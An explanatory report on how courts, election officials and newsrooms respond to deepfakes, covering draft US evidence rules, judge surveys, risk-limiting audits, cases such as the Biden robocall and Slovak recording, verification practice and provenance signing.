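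Grimm and Grossman's test accounts for the damage a fake would do. A judge who was 60% sure that a shocking video was genuine might still exclude it because jurors would find it hard to forget. Under Rule 901(c), the same video would pass the authenticity test, although the judge could still consider Rule 403. But under a balancing test, two judges who agree about the odds may reach different results, and a genuine video of a terrible crime is always prejudicial. Rule 901(c) is narrower, and lawyers could predict its results more easily.

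Delfino's approach spares jurors a task they do badly. But if the judge wrongly accepts a deepfake, the defendant can't ask the jury to reject it, which seems a serious drawback in a criminal trial.

Other scholars want no new rule. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in 2020 that courts have sufficient tools for deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. The evidence scholar Edward Cheng argues that jurors trust video because it used to be hard to fake, and that as fakes become common, they will trust it less and rely on the witness who presents it. He notes that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts generally manage this with cross-examination and experts instead of a special rule.

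Capra replies that jurors may be fooled for years before they adjust. He adds that a general discount on video would apply to real and fake videos alike, so courts would still need a way to tell them apart. Cheng's comparison with eyewitnesses also supports Capra's argument, because mistaken identifications have contributed to many wrongful convictions under ordinary rules of evidence.

### Evidence that everyone knows came from AI

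A separate draft, Rule 707, deals with output that is openly presented as AI-generated. Furman's examples include a program that compares two works of art for similarity, and a facial recognition match presented by someone who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The output is authentic in that the program did produce it, but it may be wrong.

Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses in federal court to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Draft Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. The current draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough.

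Both drafts could apply in one trial. A detector's report that a video is 86% likely to be fake is AI output, so a party who wanted to show it to jurors without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 707. The judge could be more flexible when deciding whether to admit the video, because most rules of evidence don't apply to such preliminary questions. That flexibility calls for some caution, because detectors perform unevenly on new material.

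Rule 707 drew 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Some uses of AI fall outside both drafts. *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (Delfino, 2025) describes the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas in Arizona for killing Christopher Pelkey. Pelkey's family played a nearly four-minute AI-generated video in which he appeared to address the court. The video deceived nobody and offered no expert conclusion, but it could still have influenced the judge.

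### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee's main evidence on how often deepfakes come up is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In January 2026 it wrote to all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Over 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

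The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and none produced a ruling on whether a recording was a deepfake. In one, the expert report came too late for the court to consider it. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip of an admitted video. The court file in the third contained no dispute about evidence. The fourth was a criminal case about false recordings, which came to light only when the culprit was sentenced.

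So there is little sign that deepfakes are flooding federal courts. But the survey counted accusations, so its total leaves out any fakes that went unnoticed and includes any genuine recordings that guilty defendants called fake. It also left out state courts, which handle most criminal, family and housing cases.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, Judge Victoria Kolakowski caught crude fakes among the plaintiffs' exhibits. She noticed that a witness in a video spoke in a monotone and that her mouth didn't match her words. The metadata for one video also listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' story required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. Kolakowski punished the plaintiffs by dismissing their case. She also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra called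 the fakes Kolakowski identified among the worst ever, and better ones might have passed.

Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted the rules amended, compared with five of the fifteen who had faced one. Fifteen is too few to say much, but most of those judges apparently did not conclude from their experience that the rules had failed.

### Decisions made before trial

In the survey's fourth case, *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person, though it never reached a trial jury. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed without giving a reason in the court file. The details emerged in open court in Texas in January 2026, at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. It is unclear whether the informant used AI.

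A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment. Most of the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to grand juries, which decide whether to indict, or to hearings on search warrants, bail and sentencing. A grand jury usually hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause, a lower standard than conviction requires. The accused may not know the recording exists. Few cases then reach trial. In fiscal year 2022, about nine in ten federal defendants pleaded guilty and only 2.3% went to trial, according to the Pew Research Center.

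For these decisions, hardening has to start with police and prosecutors. Before relying on an informant's recording, they could examine the device that made it and look for confirmation from a source the informant doesn't control, such as phone location data. This out-of-band confirmation works against an actor or a clever edit as well as a clone. But these checks would slow some investigations, and an honest informant may no longer have the original phone.

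Emergency orders are harder to protect from fakes. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, described how his wife could easily clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he told NBC News, and the target could lose his house and his guns. His hypothetical is plausible because judges often issue temporary orders after hearing only from the person who asks for protection. Keeping the first order short and promptly holding a hearing with both sides present is a better safeguard than demanding forensic proof first, which would leave real victims in danger, though someone falsely accused could still spend a week out of their home.

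Civil courts face similar pressure when there isn't time for a full trial. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, describes a hypothetical presidential candidate who asks a judge to stop an opponent from spreading disinformation in the weeks before an election. The judge could by mistake suppress a genuine recording or allow a fake one to circulate, and the correction might come after the vote.

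### Where the drafts stood in late 2026

The committee is holding Rule 901(c) in reserve. Furman told members in May that even if they published it that summer, it could not take effect before December 2028. They postponed the decision on whether to publish for a year, so the earliest date is now probably December 2029. Capra had argued for publishing at once, since the committee could withdraw the draft if deepfakes did not appear. Other members thought the committee should publish only when it was ready to act.

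IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta both warned in October of the difficulty deepfakes could cause American courts. OpenAI's warning carries some weight because the company makes both generators and tools for recognising their output. It undermines any plan to let software settle disputes about authenticity. It also strengthens the case for Rule 901(c), because if jurors can't recognise a fake, there is more reason for a judge to examine where the evidence came from. But it strengthens Shapiro's objection too, since a challenger without access to the device may have no evidence to offer.

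By November neither draft was in force, and Rule 901(c) had still not gone out for public comment. Law360 reported that officials were close to shelving the AI project and were struggling even to define AI. Rule 901(a) therefore still governs, and each judge decides how to apply it.

### Canada and Louisiana

Canada starts from a similar threshold. Under the Canada Evidence Act, anyone offering an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it claims to be. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance of October 2026 did not change that law. It advises judges neither to accept nor to dismiss a deepfake claim automatically, which is close to the first step of Rule 901(c) without the tougher second step. However, Canadian judges can already exclude prosecution evidence if its prejudicial effect outweighs its value as proof, which resembles Grimm and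 Grossman's test.

The council's guidance may not be enough for lawyers who want predictable results. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect more deepfakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

Since August 2025, Louisiana's Act 250 has required attorneys to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it to a court. They can face sanctions if they offer evidence that they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated, and don't disclose it. This catches some fakes before the other side has to pay to challenge them. In the dispute over the unpaid invoice, the furniture maker's lawyer would have to ask where the recording came from and perhaps check the phone company's records.

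The duty is most useful against carelessness, since the National Center for State Courts knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence. It doesn't bind people who represent themselves, and a good voice clone can still fool a diligent lawyer. A Louisiana judge must then choose, as a federal judge would, between trusting a witness who recognises the voice and asking for better proof.

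## Elections: which decisions can a fake reach?

Nobody can keep a doubtful recording from a whole electorate the way a judge can keep one from a jury. But an election also depends on decisions that officials make under written procedures, and a state can harden those procedures.

| Decision | What a fake might attempt | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Registering voters** | Add an invented voter or remove a real one with forged documents | Checks against government records and a letter to the voter |
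| **Instructing polling staff** | Close a polling station early in a senior official's voice | A callback to the number in the staff manual |
| **Counting** | Convince people that the totals are wrong | A hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots |
| **Certifying** | Persuade a local board to reject a correct result | A legal duty to certify, which courts enforce |
| **Choosing a candidate** | Mislead voters about a candidate or about how to vote | Little except a fast correction |

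### Registration and instructions

A forged document is most useful where people register remotely. US federal law requires states to ask new applicants for a driving licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, and to compare the answer with government records. A realistic picture of a licence doesn't help if the number on it matches no record, though a stolen number might pass.

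Removing a real voter may be easier. In August 2024, ProPublica reported that a flaw in Georgia's new online form let anyone request to cancel someone else's registration without the required licence number. The state fixed the form. Sending the voter a letter before any cancellation guards against such requests, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If the letter doesn't arrive, the voter can still cast a provisional ballot, which officials keep separate until they check the voter's eligibility.

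Suppose someone who sounds like the county's election director calls the manager of a polling station an hour before closing time, reports a bomb threat and tells the manager to send everyone home. The manager should call the county on the number in the staff manual. That line may be busy on election day, so the county needs to keep one free for such calls.

An official domain helps to authenticate emails and websites. Only verified American government bodies can register an address ending in .gov, so a fraudster can't buy a lookalike .gov address. But in 2022 the Center for Democracy and Technology found that only about one in four American election websites used .gov. A .gov address offers no protection if an intruder has taken over a real official's account.

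Training exercises let staff practise these checks under pressure. Before the 2024 election, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, ran exercises in which local officials had to deal with deepfakes, including some of Fontes. There is little public evidence on how much such training improves decisions in a real election.

Some false instructions are easier to undo than others. When a court order keeps a polling station open late, federal law requires late voters to use provisional ballots, which officials keep separate. If the order turns out to be fake, officials can reject those ballots. But if a fake order closes the station early, some voters will go home and not return. Election offices therefore have more reason to insist on a callback before closing a station than before extending its hours.

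### Checking the count

Most American voters mark or check a paper ballot, which a machine then counts. A risk-limiting audit uses a random sample of those ballots to test whether the reported winner really won. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008. In the version that needs the fewest ballots, a ballot-level comparison, it works like this:

1. Officials list every container of ballots and how many ballots it holds, without relying on the voting machines' data.
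2. They export the machine's reading of each ballot and check that these readings add up to the reported result.
3. People roll dice in public, and software uses the numbers to pick ballots at random.
4. Staff find each chosen ballot, read it by eye and compare it with the machine's reading.
5. They stop once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all by hand.

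Nobody has to believe a video, a phone call or the voting software. Observers can watch the dice and see every audited ballot.

Before an audit starts, officials set a risk limit, written α. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, even if a hacker who knows the audit plan caused the error. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024) instead explains a 5% limit as at most a 5% chance that a full recount would disagree with an audited result. That is the chance that a confirmed result is wrong, which can differ greatly from the risk limit. If one reported outcome in 100 were wrong (an invented figure), an audit with a 5% limit would miss at most one in 20 of those wrong outcomes, so at most about one in 2,000 of the results it confirmed would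 be wrong.

The number of ballots required depends on the margin. Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of all ballots cast. A misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives a loser's vote to the winner. If the outcome is wrong, the machine must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. The chance that a random sample of n ballots includes none of these is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299.

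Real audits draw slightly more. In the simplest version of the test, a single two-vote error in the winner's favour would force a full hand count, even if the winner had clearly won. To avoid this, auditors add a safety factor γ, often set at 1.03905. If they find no discrepancies, they can stop when

n ≥ −2γ ln(α)/μ = (2 × 1.03905 × 2.996)/0.02 ≈ 311.3

or 312 ballots. This formula is a slight simplification. The exact version, in the course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, gives 310. Each one-vote error in the winner's favour then adds about 68 ballots to the requirement, and each two-vote error adds about 341.

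The total number of ballots cast doesn't appear in the formula, so 310 ballots are enough for a city or a large state with the same percentage margin. But many voting systems can't match an individual ballot to the machine's reading of it. With those systems, officials can use ballot polling, which tests only whether the winner is far enough ahead in the random sample. This takes much more work in close contests, because the sample size grows with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

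| Winner's margin | Ballots to compare, if there are no errors | Ballots to poll, on average |
|---|---|---|
| **12%** | about 50 | about 420 |
| **2%** | about 310 | about 15,000 |
| **0.5%** | about 1,240 | about 240,000 |

### Audits in the 2026 midterms

Texas began its first compulsory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 by publicly rolling 20 ten-sided dice. The audited contests included the US Senate race, in which Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton by 12 percentage points. Sixteen states already use such audits, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

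The number of ballots an audit must count by hand depends heavily on its method. Stark (2023) calculated that Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards by hand, when a more efficient method would have needed about 1,300. In 2026 the state audited 20 contests and hand-counted over a million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). A count that large may reassure people who distrust samples, but few states would want to do one after every election.

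Kansas auditors faced a harder test because the races for governor, attorney general and secretary of state were all close. *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (Carpenter, 2026) reports that audits changed fewer than 100 votes across the three races. Republican Pat Proctor won the secretary of state's race by 5,600 votes in an election with 1.119 million voters. A separate Senate recount cost $47,500 and added two votes to one candidate's total.

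An audit can't correct a result if someone has tampered with the paper ballots. Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater". Election offices therefore put numbered seals on the ballot bags and record every transfer. They also need to require two employees to open the storeroom, or a fraudster with a clone of the director's voice might talk one employee into handing over the ballots.

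Sound evidence may still fail to persuade people. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the Texas audit "worse than useless" and demanded a check of every ballot and of voters' eligibility. An audit of the count can't establish who was eligible to vote. But the podcaster Joe Oltmann dismissed even the audit's use of dice, which stops officials from choosing which ballots to check.

Fakes can feed this distrust without altering any ballots. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board quickly pointed out that the envelopes and ballots were not real, and federal agencies attributed the video to Russia. It was apparently staged with props, so an AI detector would have had no reason to flag it.

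### When a board refuses to certify

Certification makes an election result official. Local boards mostly check that the totals add up and that staff followed procedures, so a deepfake has no direct role in their work. It could still persuade board members that something had gone wrong.

Ordinary rumours have already disrupted certification. In 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines, although they had no evidence of a particular error. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they did so by two votes to one. Such orders protect the result from a board's false beliefs, as long as the courts act before the deadline. A board that suspects a real problem can still ask for a recount or go to court.

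### What voters have heard and seen

Voters are much harder to protect, because they can choose a candidate for any reason and don't have to verify what they hear.

Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of people received a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November and falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The political consultant Steve Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, which he told the Associated Press he wouldn't pay. The company that transmitted the calls paid $1 million in a settlement.

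In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. Biden won it easily on write-in votes. There is no good estimate of how many people stayed home because of the call.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. It imitated the public broadcaster RTÉ, including its journalists. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won with 63% of first-preference votes. With such a wide margin, the fake clearly didn't change the winner, though it may have fooled some voters.

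Both fakes made claims that someone could authoritatively correct, because election officials know the voting rules and a candidate knows whether she is still running. The Slovak case of September 2023 was harder to correct. Two days before a parliamentary election, a recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. He and the journalist denied that the conversation had taken place, but they couldn't prove it as easily as Connolly could prove she was still a candidate. The recording also came out during the legally required silence before polling day, which limited how the media could respond.

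Šimečka's party came second, with 18% of the vote against 23% for Robert Fico's. Nobody measured how many people changed their vote after hearing the recording, so the claim that it decided the election is unproven. In a 2024 article for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that calling this the first election swung by a deepfake, as some commentators did, is too simple, because Slovak politicians had long spread disinformation themselves and many voters already distrusted the country's institutions.

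Synthetic content was more common in the 2026 American midterms, and campaigns openly produced much of it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads that used AI-generated material, most without disclosing it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The count includes any AI-generated material, so not all of these ads were necessarily deceptive. Dale Leal (2026) points out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rules govern the use of AI in political campaigns.

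A deepfake ad appeared in the Texas race between Paxton and Talarico. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry such ads will also make voters doubt real footage. The Texas audit can establish whether Talarico received more votes, but not whether any voter chose a candidate because of a fake.

Chatbots may not help voters much in spotting fakes. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves. Dedicated detectors also struggle with political deepfakes.

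### How many votes change?

Research on ordinary political ads suggests that a single fake usually changes few votes. A 2020 study by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments on about 34,000 Americans and found that seeing an ad changed people's intended vote by about 0.7 percentage points on average. A deepfake of a scandal might have a larger effect than an ordinary ad, or a smaller one if viewers have already learnt to distrust such clips.

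Small effects can still decide close races. Proctor's race in Kansas would have been tied if 2,800 of his supporters, a quarter of 1% of everyone who voted, had switched to his opponent. But to change that many votes, a fake would have to reach a large share of the electorate, and its effect would have to survive any rebuttal and last until polling day.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for defences outside AI models, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from a database that *WIRED* compiled in 2024. Half showed no intent to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. For each deceptive deepfake, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, because people accept claims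 that suit their existing views.

The review is good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about later ones. A journalistic database misses fakes that circulate in private messages, and a few hundred dollars per item is still expensive for someone who wants thousands of different items.

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had similarly argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People won't necessarily see more misinformation when more is produced, since their attention is limited and most get little of their news from unreliable sources. Greater realism adds little when a crude fake or a false caption already satisfies people who want to believe it. Personalised messages are also hard to deliver to the right people, and earlier studies found that they had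 limited effects.

Newer research challenges the last of these points. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4, a language model. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. However, the participants had agreed to a debate, while most voters can scroll past a political message.

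The argument about demand also seems weaker for fakes like the Irish one. Connolly's supporters did not want to hear that she had withdrawn, but anyone who believed the bulletin might have stayed at home. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is more convincing for smears of a disliked politician than for false news of a cancelled vote or a closed polling station. A politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, though experiments suggest that this doesn't always work.

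### Warning the public

An official warning can limit the damage, but it also draws attention to the fake and may look like government interference in the campaign. Canada has tried to settle in advance who should decide whether to issue one. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, created in 2019, a panel of five senior civil servants monitors threats during federal campaigns. If an incident, or several together, threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election, the panel tells the public. This keeps the decision away from ministers who are running for office.

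The panel made no such announcement in the elections of 2019, 2021 or 2025. Its threshold is high, and a fake that misled voters in one district might not meet it. Morris Rosenberg, a former senior official who evaluated the protocol after the 2021 election, recommended studying further whether to lower the threshold. In 2025 other officials held regular public briefings instead, and in one they described a campaign on the Chinese app WeChat about the prime minister, Mark Carney. Such briefings let officials mention a smaller incident without suggesting that the whole election is in danger.

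### Running the vote again

Bernardi and colleagues list rerunning an election as a remedy for extreme cases with robust evidence of manipulation. Romania's experience shows how disruptive this can be. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence files then described coordinated promotion on TikTok and undeclared campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, when some Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

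The court mentioned the misuse of AI in its reasons, but its decision didn't depend on any particular deepfake. Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the decision even though it removed her opponent's lead. President Klaus Iohannis stayed on after his term should have ended, then resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May. By then the new president was more than five months overdue, and many of Georgescu's voters believed the state had stolen his victory.

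The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances. It added that courts should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public can't examine it. That seems right, but evidence about online influence is often hard to publish and even harder to connect to votes.

Malawi's judges had firmer evidence when they annulled the 2019 presidential election. They found widespread irregularities, including results sheets altered with correction fluid, and the opposition candidate won the new vote in 2020. A court can't tell from a ballot whether a fake video influenced the voter. If courts annulled elections whenever a convincing fake had circulated, a party that expected to lose would have a reason to release one.

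## Journalism: can verification replace the trusted recording?

Few voters check a recording themselves, so a lot depends on whether a newsroom publishes it. Publication is the newsroom's decision point, and an editor can hold a clip until somebody has traced its source. News organisations did this long before generative AI, mostly to catch real footage with a false caption. They now have to use the same methods to catch footage of events that never happened.

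### From upload to broadcast

On 1 January 2024 an earthquake struck Ishikawa, Japan, and a video of a mudslide appeared online. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes how the news agency checked it. Staff read the video's metadata for the device, date and coordinates, knowing that anyone can alter these. They spoke to the person who filmed it and obtained the original file. They compared the buildings, trees, fencing and hills with Google Street View. The US Geological Survey confirmed a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in the area, and a satellite image from the next day showed the mudslide.

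Most newsrooms also search for the earliest copy of a clip, often by running stills from it through a reverse image search. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) recommends this because people who make fake videos "are rarely very creative" and usually reshare old ones. Once ABC News has found the person who filmed a clip, it asks when, how and why they filmed it. The journalists' network GIJN advises finding out as much as possible about uploaders before contacting them.

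Shadows help to establish the time. If a post 2 metres high casts a shadow of 3.5 metres, the sun's height above the horizon, h, satisfies

tan h = 2/3.5

which makes h about 30°. At a given place and date, the sun is that high at most once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. Free software called SunCalc does the astronomy, and Poynter (2026) recommends it alongside Street View. Weather records are another check, since a sunny street is suspicious if it rained there all day.

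The Associated Press (AP) has long admitted that these checks fall short of proof. In a notice attached to one eyewitness video, which Poynter (2012) reproduces, the agency warned that such material "cannot be absolutely verified" and listed the checks that the video had passed. In its 2023 guidance on AI, which Poynter (2023) quotes, the AP tells journalists to trace the original source, run a reverse image search and look for similar reports. It also says that it will not transmit AI-generated images that it even suspects of showing something false.

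### What a generator can supply

| Check | Against recycled footage | Against synthetic footage |
|---|---|---|
| **Earliest copy** | Often finds the original event | Finds nothing, because a new fake has no earlier copy |
| **Original file** | Someone who copied the clip doesn't have it | A forger can produce a file with false metadata |
| **Questions to the person who filmed** | Expose someone who wasn't there | Still useful, but a forger can invent a witness |
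| **Landmarks, shadows and weather** | Reveal the wrong place or date | Weaker if the forger starts from a real photo of the place |
| **Other angles** | Confirm that several people saw the event | Weaker if one forger can generate them all |
| **Records from elsewhere** | Contradict a false caption | As useful as before |

Finding no matches in a reverse image search used to be mildly reassuring, but now neither a genuine new clip nor a new fake will have any. Location checks are also somewhat less useful, because a forger who starts from a genuine frame, as Liang and colleagues did, gets the street and shadows right.

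Several clips of the same event are convincing only if they come from different people. Suppose an editor puts the odds that an event happened at 1 to 50, and that each clip is ten times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. Three independent clips multiply the odds by 1,000, to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If one forger could have made all three, they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single clip, which would leave the probability at about 17%. Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* says that multiple angles add credibility but warns that AI is learning to produce them.

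Forgers can't control seismometers or satellites, but these help only with large events. To verify something smaller, such as an arrest in a side street, a newsroom needs the person who filmed it, the neighbours, the police, or a local reporter who can go and look. Some new software helps to find these people. Press Gazette reports that the AP used its AP Verify tool to reach the person who had filmed a flood in Texas. By contrast, Storyful, a company that verifies footage for newsrooms, considers AI detectors too unreliable for newsroom use, according to The Media Copilot's *Can you trust that clip*.

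The investigator Giancarlo Fiorella argues that the core verification methods remain valid, but AI adds work and uncertainty and raises the standard of evidence for publication. Because of that higher standard, some real footage goes unpublished. Verification staff already leave out some videos they think are probably real.

### The freelancer who didn't exist

Text lacks the visual clues, such as shadows, that can be used to check an image. In 2025 at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, which quoted people who apparently did not exist. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, describes how Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, became suspicious after Blanchard offered him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains.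 Furedi couldn't find the town and asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made. Blanchard's reply ignored his request, and Gravemont turned out to be invented.

Wired had published a Blanchard feature in May about couples who married inside video games. It became suspicious when the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both classified it as likely human work, but a closer look at the article's details exposed it. Tobitt, in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, reports Wired's admission that the article had received neither a proper fact-check nor an edit by someone more senior, both of which first-time contributors should generally get. Wired already had a procedure that might well have stopped the article,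 but staff had not followed it.

Each published article also made the next one easier to place, because Blanchard could send editors links to earlier ones. An editor who had turned Blanchard down wrote that he might have been fooled if he had seen those bylines first. The bylines looked like endorsements from several outlets, but none of the outlets had established who the writer was.

All six publications have withdrawn the articles or said that they would. Wired says it has taken steps to prevent a repeat, and Index on Censorship began reviewing its processes. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor who had also rejected Blanchard, had started asking writers for identification from their interviewees. A forger can fake a document too, so a call to an independently obtained number may be a better check. Another editor accidentally found a simpler test by making up an interviewee to illustrate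 what the magazine wanted. Blanchard promised to speak to that person.

### A watermark on the evening news

On 15 February 2026 the German broadcaster ZDF showed a report about children's fear of immigration raids in the United States. One clip was AI-generated, and another showed a 2022 arrest in Florida, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* describes the AI-generated clip, which appeared to show officers separating a mother from her children and carried a video generator's watermark. The presenter had just warned viewers that some videos of such raids were not real.

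ZDF's problem was not a lack of better detection technology. The synthetic clip was already marked, and a reverse image search might have caught the old one. According to heise online's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, the broadcaster even had authentic pictures for the same passage and had used them in a version shown two days earlier.

ZDF first blamed a "technical error". Brussels Signal's *German state broadcaster recalls US correspondent over AI clip of ICE arrest* (2026) reports that it then recalled its New York correspondent and that its editor-in-chief promised a set of measures. Particle News' *ZDF unveils five-point plan after AI imagery failures in heute journal* lists AI training, stricter source checks, revised workflows, a stronger early-warning system and more footage shot by ZDF itself. The revised workflows could matter most if they keep a clip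 off air until a second person has confirmed its source, because training alone would still leave the decision to someone in a hurry.

### Signing the news

Newsrooms also have to protect their own name. In April 2022, a fake BBC report with the broadcaster's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station. Laura Ellis of the BBC told IBC that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". A provenance record would let viewers check whether a video came from the BBC.

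Attaching such records has proved difficult. Journalists, researchers and technologists discussed the problem at a New York workshop in June 2026, which led to Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line*. According to Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*, participants said the C2PA standard is hard to implement successfully because it affects every step from camera to website and needs constant retesting. Some newsrooms don't even publish ordinary, unsigned information with their pictures. IPTC's *ZDF Heute*, a July 2026 check by the news industry's technical standards body, found no source or location entries for the images it sampled from that news site.

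There is little evidence on how many readers notice provenance records in everyday use, and few social networks display them. In a 2023 experiment, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in Britain and the United States a simulated social media feed with provenance information. The information often made participants doubt deceptive posts, as intended, but when the record was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved honest ones. In an opinion essay, *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, Wihbey (2025) argues that many people no longer care whether content is authentic, and that a certificate is worthless to anyone who distrusts the certifier. The essay doesn't measure how common these attitudes are.

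Widespread signing would also make unsigned recordings easier to deny, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Let π be the share of all recordings that are fake and σ the share of authentic ones that are signed. If forgers can't sign anything, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake is

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − σ))

If 5% of recordings are fake and none are signed, 5% of unsigned recordings are fake. If 90% of authentic recordings are signed, that share rises to 34%, even though there are no more fakes than before. A witness whose old phone can't sign recordings would have more trouble convincing an editor, and a politician caught on that phone could more easily claim the recording was fake.

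### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The main experiments on this question suggest that falsely calling a real scandal fake works better against a written story than against a video. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five surveys with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched it on video.

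In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement falsely calling the story or video fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true. The other accused political opponents. The table gives the change in support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations:

| | Text, all studies | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
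|---|---|---|---|
| **"Nobody can know what is true"** | +0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| **"My opponents are behind this"** | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

A single false denial substantially reduced opposition to a politician when the scandal was reported in text. In the first study, 44% of those who read about a scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. General trust in the media did not fall.

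It is less clear that the politicians gained from fakes becoming common. The false claim of misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it was not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to issue. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake when responding to video, but only had to deny the story when responding to text.

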